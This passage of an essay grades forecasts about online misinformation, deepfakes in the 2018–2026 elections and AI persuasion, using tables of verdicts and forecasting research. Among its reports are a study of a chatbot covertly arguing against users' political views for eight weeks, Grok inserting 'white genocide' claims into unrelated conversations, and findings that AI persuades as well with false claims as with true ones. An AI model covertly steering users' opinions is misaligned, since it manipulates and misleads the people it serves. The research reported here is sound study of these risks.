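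Concern has stayed high while measured exposure to untrustworthy sites fell. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 72% of adults called false information online a major threat to their country. The experts the Forum surveyed for its January 2026 report ranked misinformation and disinformation second among risks for the next two years, down from first in 2024 and 2025. Part of that concern is about AI, which the exposure studies from 2016 to 2020 do not cover.

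### Verdicts

Gartner's main forecast was wrong by a wide margin under any definition of false information narrow enough to test. Its forecast of a law came true in 2018, when France gave judges the power to order the removal of false information during election campaigns. Gartner also predicted a tenfold increase in commercial projects to detect false information, but this cannot be checked because nobody seems to have counted such projects in 2017.

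| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and movements using networks to manipulate what populations believe (Arquilla and Ronfeldt) | Borne out | Contested, as to whether it changes beliefs |
| False rumours online doing harm before corrections arrive (World Economic Forum) | Borne out | Supported for brief market falls; contested for violence |
| Attempts to control false information doing harm themselves (World Economic Forum) | Borne out | Not applicable, because governments did it |
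| Most people in rich countries consuming more falsehood than truth by 2022 (Gartner) | Failed | Unsupported |
| Ten times as many commercial projects to detect fake news by 2018 (Gartner) | Unresolved, for lack of a count | Not applicable |
| A major country legislating against false information by 2020 (Gartner) | Borne out | Not applicable |
| Facts losing their influence on opinion (post-truth claims) | Unresolved, for lack of an earlier measurement | Unsupported |
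| A general rise in conspiracy beliefs (implied by post-truth claims) | Failed in the United States to 2021 | Unsupported |

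## 2018 to 2026: forecasts about AI and public reasoning that have come due

The studies that found little fake news in Americans' media diets mostly used data from 2016 to 2020, when making a convincing fake still took skill. Some forecasters expected AI to make fakes easy to produce and impossible to detect, and others later expected chatbots to persuade people to change their opinions. Enough of these forecasts have now come due to grade them.

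### The deepfake warnings of 2017 and 2018

A deepfake is a video, picture or sound recording that AI has made or altered so that someone appears to say or do something they did not. In its 2017 list, Gartner wrongly predicted more false information than true, but it did better in forecasting that by 2020 AI would create fakes faster than other AI could detect them. In June 2020 Facebook published the results of a contest to build deepfake detectors, and the winner was right about only 65% of videos that were new to it. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Washington Post in 2019 that people working on synthetic video outnumbered those working on detecting it by 100 to 1.

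Aviv Ovadya, then chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, gave the best-known warning. *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, an interview for BuzzFeed News (Warzel, 2018), reports that a few weeks before the 2016 election he warned technologists of a coming "Infocalypse". In 2018 he was more worried. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, he wrote that society was "careening toward an infopocalypse", meaning a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas, and asked whether it would do more harm if everyone believed lies or if no one believed anything.

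His forecast is hard to grade because it was conditional. He wrote that people "may soon find out" unless they took immediate action, and he did not say how much action would be enough. But neither of his two bad outcomes has happened. Polls show no general rise in conspiracy beliefs in the United States up to 2021. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 44% of people in the countries it surveyed trusted most news most of the time in 2018, and 40% did in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures show a modest decline, though the set of countries changed between the surveys.

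The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron made a narrower forecast in 2018. They expected that once people knew recordings could be faked, politicians would dismiss real ones as fake, and they called this benefit to the guilty the "liar's dividend". Politicians have since tried this, as when Donald Trump claimed in August 2024 that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd that thousands of people had seen. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that the tactic can work. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when people had watched it on video, the kind of evidence deepfakes were expected to discredit.

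### A bet with a deadline

*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) described a bet among researchers on whether, by the end of 2018, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The bet had clearer terms than most forecasts about deepfakes. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" side and tiki drinks for the "no" side, which included Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard-MIT initiative on the ethics of AI.

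The "no" side appears to have been right. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the 2018 midterms, and when the Washington Post interviewed Farid the following year, AI videos had still not caused a political scandal in the United States. A much simpler trick had caused one, when someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that her speech sounded slurred. People watched the video more than 3 million times.

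An article in the AI Incident Database explains why the "yes" side was too early. The deepfakes of 2018 mostly came from pairs of programs trained against each other. One program generated faces, the other classified them as real or fake, and the first learned to produce faces that the second classified as real. This method required many images and considerable expertise, and the results were still not realistic or accessible enough for political use in 2018, 2020 or the 2022 midterms.

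### The elections of 2024

By 2024 the technical obstacle had largely disappeared. In January, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats got a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. More than 60 countries held elections that year, and experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, reported the fears of two political consultants, Julius van de Laar and Craig Oliver, and noted that 44,000 votes in three states had decided the 2020 election.

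The Forum's ranking measures how worried its experts were, so no event could have shown it to be wrong, but the consultants' warning can be compared with what happened. Trump won the three closest states that decided the 2024 election by a combined margin of about 230,000 votes, and nobody has produced evidence that deepfakes changed anywhere near that many. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Biden won the primary easily. The consultant who had commissioned the call faced a $6 million fine, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

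Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reports that 39 of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the government could not punish a real one. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the makers could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

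Other counts were low too. The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 cases of AI fakes or disinformation that went viral during Britain's general election campaign, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year, although Meta had an interest in a low figure. All of these counts leave out undetected fakes, which would include any perfect ones. But a fake that changes an election has to reach a lot of people, including the opponents it attacks, who have a strong reason to investigate it.

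The best evidence for the Forum's fear came in December 2024, when Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. The government blamed a coordinated campaign on TikTok. As far as investigators have shown, however, the campaign relied more on networks of accounts and paid influencers than on deepfakes.

Two forecasts from 2023 that AI would not lead to a misinformation apocalypse held up in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that making false content had never been the hard part of spreading misinformation. In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that people who want misinformation can already find plenty, and that most people ignore it, so a larger supply should make little difference.

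### The elections of 2025 and 2026

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake video circulated that imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster and showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing. This was close to the scenario experts had feared since 2018, a realistic video released too late for a proper correction. Connolly's campaign denounced it within hours, and she won with 63% of the vote. Given that margin, the video did not decide the result, but the effect it would have in a close race is still unknown.

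The American midterms of November 2026 were different in scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looks for ads that campaigns made or enhanced with AI. Its counts rose quickly:

| Date of count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | Not compared here |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | More than $137 million |

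The May count is from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September count is from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures are from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), which reports that the equivalent spending in the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The Wesleyan project says its totals are almost certainly too low because many states don't require campaigns to label AI.

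Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put their Democratic opponents in invented scenes (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). In one ad that PolitiFact examined, a lifelike version of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, appears to proclaim that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries her children past him.

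A 2018 forecast that campaigns would openly broadcast deepfakes of their opponents would have been right about 2026. But the spending total overstates the amount of deception, because it includes ads that used AI only for some of their visuals, and 48% of those found by May carried a disclaimer. Spending also shows that campaigns thought the ads were worth running, but it doesn't show that the ads changed votes.

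*Generative Propaganda* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who make this material, helps explain why so much of it is recognisable as AI. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because a deceptive attack could bring a lawsuit or damage their reputation. On this account, better technology would not by itself lead campaigns to deceive more. Lawsuits are less of a threat to foreign governments. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them.

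*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes that operation. It also covers tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, of how popular chatbots handle election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, sometimes including their own. Gartner's forecast about detection therefore still looked right six years after its date, at least for the tools ordinary voters have.

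### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 report on the near future of AI, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a story for 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a story for 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He aimed for the most realistic detailed story he could manage, but expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

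*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024. It marked 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong, which is very good for such a detailed story. The grader spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, but had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about its effects on society. His claims about propaganda and censorship fit that impression.

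**Persuasion by trial and error.** Kokotajlo expected developers to train models on polling data, rewarding whatever content "pushes people towards opinion X". He expected political campaigns to do this a lot "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Harris ran in 2024 but lost. The technique works in the laboratory. In a 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models specifically to persuade made them up to about 50% more persuasive. Campaigns would have no reason to announce that they use the technique, so whether they have done so on a large scale is unknown.

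**Automated censorship.** In Kokotajlo's story for 2024, social media software steers people away from hate speech, partly by learning which posts make a user less likely to write something "worthy of censorship" over the following two days. American platforms did the opposite. Elon Musk loosened Twitter's rules after buying it in 2022, and Meta loosened its own in January 2025. Kokotajlo's forecast that China would pursue the technology "with more gusto" looks more accurate. In 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive posts in Chinese.

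In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 the internet would be divided into territories "ruled by different censorship-and-propaganda regimes". The Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin would each have one, and most people would mostly stay in one of them. A "Christian Coalition" would have its own email and payment systems. The forecast was wrong about the West. Some people on the left moved from X to Bluesky and some on the right to Truth Social, but in 2025 Pew found that 84% of American adults used YouTube and 71% used Facebook. The forecast was more accurate about China and Russia. China already had a separate internet in 2021, and Russia has since blocked the main American social networks and promoted a state-backed messaging app, though it did this with laws and blocking equipment rather than persuasive AI.

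He expected "patchwork" rules that would cover only some kinds of propaganda or some kinds of speaker. American law on AI in political ads fits this description well.

In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots. The forecast was bold at the time, but the number turned out to be too low.

He also thought people would look back on 2021 as a golden age with less conformism, censorship and polarization. He gave no measure for any of these. American platforms probably remove less political speech now than in 2021.

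Kokotajlo judges his forecasts more harshly than his admirers do. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026), an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says of AI propaganda, "I think I basically missed this." He thinks it did happen, but on a smaller scale than he feared. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and his best explanation is that he assumed they would continue and the right would build its own services in response. Instead the companies stopped, and some of them changed sides. He is still very unsure how large the effect was, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks it could be as large as he forecast or close to nothing.

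### Can AI out-argue people?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

The first famous result was encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, replied to each person's reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met deep emotional needs and that facts could do little to change them. Later trials have found similar effects, but other experiments have shown that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

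None of that shows that AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

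| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with an unrelated chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It helped them only slightly, if at all. Normally the AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length removed its advantage. It then made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

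In that study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had misled them. AI's ability to persuade, which reduced conspiracy beliefs in Costello's experiment, can therefore also spread false beliefs if a developer or user wants it to.

The AI also got people to donate more money. It competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, each trying to get participants to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

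Altman's forecast was right about persuasion in text. Nobody has run a comparable test of persuasion by speech or in person, which is how canvassers and politicians do much of their work. Whether persuasion came "well before" general intelligence depends on how one defines general intelligence.

Most of the effect then wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

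### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay. A company that wanted to change opinions in ordinary life would have to be more discreet, because obvious attempts can draw ridicule. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok became a national joke when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Kokotajlo told Collier that anyone serious about steering voters would instead give a chatbot "a very slight tilt".

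Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something very similar. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

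The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight effect.

One reason was that the chatbot had few chances to make its argument. The researchers had chosen a topic connected to jobs, money and AI, and after five weeks they added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often and were no more persuaded. A 50-word remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a real debate.

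Participants who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that deployed such a chatbot could lose customers.

The contrast between 21 points and 1 is a little unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes afterwards. Judging by Hackenburg's follow-up, most of it would have faded within months. The covert effect also looked larger among people who had an opening for the topic in the last day, though still well below the open conversation's. The experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could train a model to persuade, which might work better.

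### From one conversation to a whole electorate

A simplified calculation shows how a large effect in a trial can become a small one in a country:

change in average opinion = share of people reached × effect on each person × share of the effect that lasts

If a campaign gets 5% of voters into a conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's experiments, average agreement among all voters rises by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points on the 100-point scale. Several months later, about 0.1 points of that rise remain. If the other side reaches as many people with an equally persuasive AI, the two effects roughly cancel out.

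Reaching even 5% would be difficult if voters had to start the conversation. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. People who do raise politics also tend to have firm opinions already.

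The effect on society could still be large. A shift of 0.6 points can decide a close election if it comes in the final week and hasn't faded by election day. Campaigns don't have to wait for voters to ask, since they already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle and an AI can answer every reply. Competing campaigns can offset each other because each can rent the same AI, but a developer that biased its own chatbot would push all of its users in one direction with no opponent to offset the effect.

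Like the Facebook trials, these experiments do not measure effects on people who take no part in them. If journalists, teachers and politicians get their facts from a chatbot, its errors can reach people who never use one. There is no evidence yet that this is happening on a large scale, but neither Hackenburg's design nor Velez's could detect it.

### Failed, or only early?

Forecasters who miss their dates often say they were early. This excuse is fair only if the event they described later happened for the reason they gave, since without that condition anyone could use it to defend a failed forecast.

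The "yes" side of the 2018 bet can reasonably claim to have been early. In July 2024 Musk reposted a campaign video of Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her incompetent. Its maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk did not, and the post drew more than 100 million views. It would arguably have won the bet six years late, once the technology had become cheap, which is what that side had been waiting for. Judging by the spending of 2026, those who expected AI fakes to fill the 2024 campaign were also early about the quantity. They can't claim to have been early about the effect on results, because cheap and convincing tools were available in 2024 and no one can identify a result that deepfakes decided.

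Kokotajlo's forecast that AI would drive the Western left and right onto separate networks failed outright. By 2026 they had not separated, even though the AI he expected to cause it existed. Ovadya's infopocalypse could still come, but his warning that it may happen "soon" gets weaker with each year that it doesn't.

### Verdicts

A forecast that came true late counts as failed for its date, with a note.

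| Forecast | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Deepfakes** | | |
| AI making fakes faster than AI can detect them by 2020 (Gartner) | Borne out | Not applicable |
| A catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas (Ovadya) | Unresolved, with indirect evidence against it | Unsupported |
| Politicians escaping blame by calling real evidence fake (Chesney and Citron) | Partly borne out | Supported for written reports; unsupported for video |
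| A candidate deepfake with 2 million views before debunking, by the end of 2018 ("yes" side of the bet) | Failed, but arguably early | Not applicable |
| **Elections** | | |
| Misinformation as the most severe short-term risk (World Economic Forum, 2024) | Unresolved, because it ranks worries | Contested |
| Deepfakes deciding the American election of 2024 (van de Laar and Oliver, who said only that they could) | Failed | Unsupported |
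| No AI misinformation apocalypse (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Borne out to 2024 | Not applicable |
| ***What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo)** | | |
| Much more AI propaganda | Partly borne out, on a smaller scale | Contested, as to whether it changes opinions |
| Campaigns training AI on what shifts opinion | Unresolved, for lack of public evidence | Supported in the laboratory |
| Western platforms using AI to prevent forbidden speech | Failed | Unsupported |
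| Separate networks for the Western left and right | Failed | Unsupported |
| Separate Chinese and Russian networks | Borne out | Unsupported for AI, because governments did it |
| Patchwork regulation | Borne out | Not applicable |
| Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | Borne out, and too low | Not applicable |
| **Persuasion** | | |
| AI more persuasive than the best human persuaders (Altman) | Borne out for conversations in text | Supported |
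| Strange outcomes for society as a result (Altman) | Unresolved, because he named none | Unsupported |

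## Who was right, which errors recur, and what this means for forecasting AI

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo correctly forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, but wrongly forecast that the Western left and right would move to separate networks. Many earlier forecasters had similarly mixed records. The table compares 22 forecasts, a small, hand-picked sample that favours famous people and claims clear enough to grade, so the totals can only suggest patterns. A "sceptic" is someone who expected the technology to change little, for good or ill.

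| Forecast | Background | Outlook | Conditional | Horizon | Trend | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed citizens (Gore, 1994) | Politician | Optimist | No | None | Failed in the US to 2007 | Contested |
| One world community with shared values (Ehlers, 1995) | Politician | Optimist | No | None | Failed | Unsupported |
| China unable to control the internet (Clinton, 2000) | Politician | Optimist | No | None | Failed | Unsupported |
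| Technology furthering China's liberalisation (Hundley and colleagues, 2003) | Policy analysts | Optimist | No | 5–15 years | Failed | Unsupported |
| Children who do not know nationalism (Negroponte, 1997) | Technologist | Optimist | No | 20 years | Failed | Unsupported |
| Speech without fear of coercion (Barlow, 1996) | Internet activist | Optimist | No | None | Failed | Contested |
| Networks not making government more democratic (Stoll, 1995) | Astronomer and early internet user | Sceptic | No | None | Borne out | Contested |
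| Anonymous editing making Wikipedia unreliable (Keen, 2007) | Internet entrepreneur | Pessimist | No | None | Failed for most subjects | Contested |
| Most people consuming more falsehood than truth (Gartner, 2017) | Technology analysts | Pessimist | No | 5 years | Failed | Unsupported |
| Separate networks for the Western left and right (Kokotajlo, 2021) | AI forecaster | Pessimist | No | 5 years | Failed | Unsupported |
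| No AI misinformation apocalypse (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) | Computer scientists | Sceptic | No | None | Borne out to 2024 | Not applicable |
| AI out-persuading the best humans (Altman, 2023) | AI executive | Neither | No | None | Borne out in text | Supported |
| Networks strengthening existing forces (Agre, 1999) | Information scholar | Neither | Yes | None | Partly borne out | Supported |
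| Wider access dividing scientists with narrow tastes (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997) | Business-school researchers | Neither | Yes | None | Unresolved | Contested |
| People reading mostly their own side (Sunstein, 2001) | Law professor | Pessimist | No | None | Failed for news sites to 2009; partly borne out on Facebook | Contested |
| Growing polarization (Sunstein, 2001) | Law professor | Pessimist | No | None | Borne out in the US | Contested |
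| Volunteers writing a good encyclopedia (Benkler, 2006) | Law professor | Optimist | No | None | Borne out | Supported |
| The internet not necessarily threatening autocrats (Kalathil and Boas, 2003) | Political researchers | Sceptic | No | None | Borne out | Supported |
| Networks helping citizens mobilise (Diamond, 2010) | Political scientist | Optimist | Partly | None | Borne out | Supported |
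| Dictators using the internet for control (Morozov, 2011) | Writer | Pessimist | No | None | Borne out | Supported |
| Social media failing to produce risky protest (Gladwell, 2010) | Journalist | Sceptic | No | None | Failed | Unsupported |
| False rumours doing harm before corrections arrive (World Economic Forum, 2013) | Expert panel | Pessimist | Yes | 10 years | Borne out | Supported for market falls; contested for violence |

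Eleven forecasts failed and nine came true, counting each mixed verdict by its first part. Six of the eight optimistic forecasts failed, compared with four of the seven pessimistic ones and one of the four sceptical ones.

Sceptics have an advantage because most forecast upheavals never happen. When Luu looked at the economist Bryan Caplan's record, Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic expectations. Luu points out that this method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

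Four of the five forecasts in the table with a stated deadline failed. The fifth, from the World Economic Forum, came true, but it said only that harm "could" happen. This doesn't mean that deadlines make forecasters less accurate, because a forecast without one can stay open indefinitely instead of failing.

### Did insiders do worse than social scientists?

Five of the eight forecasts by people who worked on technology or were familiar with it failed, compared with one of the seven by social scientists and legal scholars. Some of this gap comes from the kind of claim each group made. Negroponte's forecast that a generation of children would forget about nationalism was harder to fulfil than Kalathil and Boas's, which required only that a few dictatorships survive.

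The groups also overlap. Philip Agre trained in computer science before he became a critic of technological determinism. Social research did not guarantee accuracy. Christopher Kedzie had statistics on 140 countries and still overestimated how much email would promote democracy.

Comparing people who disagreed about the same question is more informative. Yochai Benkler, a law professor who had studied how volunteers cooperate, was right about Wikipedia, while Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur, was mostly wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who had asked what limits the spread of misinformation, did better on AI fakes in the 2024 elections than two political consultants. In both cases the better forecasters had studied what the outcome depended on, which matters more than their job titles.

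### Did conditional forecasts do better?

None of the three conditional forecasts failed, but a condition can make a forecast hard to disprove. For example, Aviv Ovadya warned of catastrophe unless people acted, a warning that fits almost any outcome. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson stated their condition clearly, but nobody has measured whether scientists' tastes are narrow enough to meet it.

Agre made a riskier forecast because his model implied that effects would differ between places and between people. Studies of Russian hate crime, African protests and American news audiences later found such differences. So his forecast did better on its merits, though one good example is weak evidence for conditional forecasts in general.

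A forecaster can close the loophole by also saying how likely the condition is:

chance of outcome = (chance the condition holds × chance of outcome if it does) + (chance it does not hold × chance of outcome if it does not)

Suppose someone thinks strict AI regulation has a 30% chance of happening, and that trust in news has a 20% chance of falling with it and a 50% chance without it. Their overall forecast that trust will fall is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 41%, and graders can score it whether or not the regulation happens.

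### Six errors and their exceptions

Forecasters can overestimate people's demand for information. Al Gore assumed that people would become better informed once they had access to it. Bill Clinton made a similar assumption about China, where many students in one experiment ignored free software for getting round censorship. Forecasters can also underestimate demand. Kokotajlo's forecast of the number of chatbot users was bold but still too low, and the Chinese students whom researchers paid to read foreign news kept reading it after the payments stopped. Looking at how people already use a free substitute, such as the evening news in Gore's day, can help forecasters estimate demand.

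Forecasts that information technology would have the same effect everywhere did badly. Mobile internet reduced trust in government only where the government did not censor it, and partisan dislike rose in some rich democracies but fell in others. But phones or social networks helped protests to grow in places as different as Africa, Russia and China. This effect may hold in many settings because it requires little more than people learning that others are protesting.

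Early users can mislead forecasters because they tend to be keener and more skilled than later users. About half of the experts canvassed in 2004 had been online before 1993, and Jamais Cascio later admitted that futurists like him had looked at blogs and search engines and missed emotion. Clifford Stoll also judged by early users, but he drew the right lesson from how few voters read a candidate's papers online. If even enthusiasts ignore something, most other people probably will too.

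Clinton expected China's censors to fail because they could not block everything, but the censors learned to block selectively. Evgeny Morozov did better because he expected rulers to adapt. Forecasters who expect adaptation can still get its direction wrong. For example, Kokotajlo expected American platforms to tighten their rules, but they loosened them.

American partisan dislike was growing before the web existed, yet many people have treated the rise of polarization alongside social media as proof that social media caused it. A flat trend is equally poor proof that a technology had no effect. For example, Americans' average score on political knowledge stayed flat, but it probably hid a widening gap between people who enjoy the news and everyone else.

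Gartner's forecast about falsehood is the clearest example of excessive pessimism after 2016. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, now applies a "pessimism calibration" to its experts' answers in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which implies that the group considers the raw answers too pessimistic. But the pessimists were not simply following a mood, because democracy did decline, and Sunstein, Keen and Morozov had all published their warnings before 2016.

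Luu looked informally at well-known pessimists and concluded that they were no more accurate than optimists and reasoned in much the same way. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, then changed the text to "1970s and 1980s" when that didn't happen.

### What research on forecasters has found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of dated forecasts from political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He found that the experts struggled to beat outsiders to their field, or a simple rule that assumes events will keep happening at their past rate. People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, a reading that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

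Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Style of thinking separated the better experts from the worse ones. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than those he called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Negroponte looks like a hedgehog, with digital technology as his big idea. Sunstein also looks like a hedgehog, but he was right about polarization.

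The newer paper tests forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The table gives average Brier scores across forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. The last column is roughly what someone would have scored by always forecasting the rate at which such events turned out to happen, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

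| Subject | Specialists | Others | Always stating the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times faster than errors about nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Building a bomb takes materials, visible programmes and years of work, which specialists can follow. Public reasoning is probably more like borders, because many groups affect it and few of them need such programmes to do so. The evidence is slight, since the 1988 round had only 13 forecasters and the 1997 round had 34, and they answered in a hurry on a coarse scale. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated that the nuclear specialists' lead would have vanished if a nuclear war had occurred, and grown if Iran had built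 a bomb.

A larger test, a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier contests), is now partly complete. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate all technology.

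Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on the risks of the coming century, so a good record of predicting AI benchmark results a year ahead is weak evidence that someone understands AI's long-term effects on society.

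The tournament and the record on elections suggest that AI forecasters can make opposite errors at the same time. Those in the tournament underestimated what the technology would soon be able to do, while those who expected deepfakes to decide the 2024 election overestimated its effect on voters.

### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree about futurists

Luu took a list of well-known futurists from Wikipedia and graded the predictions that were specific enough to check. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Michio Kaku 3% and Ray Kurzweil 7%, though an associate of Kurzweil's had claimed 86% for him. For comparison, Luu also looked at people remembered for good predictions. Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon, scored about 50%. Microsoft's leaders in the early 1990s described the coming internet with what Luu calls "uncanny accuracy", but their memos were too vague about dates to score.

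Luu attributes accurate prediction to deep knowledge of the subject. In 1998 Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Someone who understood what people used phone lines for would not have made that mistake. The accurate predictors also criticised their own past errors, while the futurists mostly advertised their successes.

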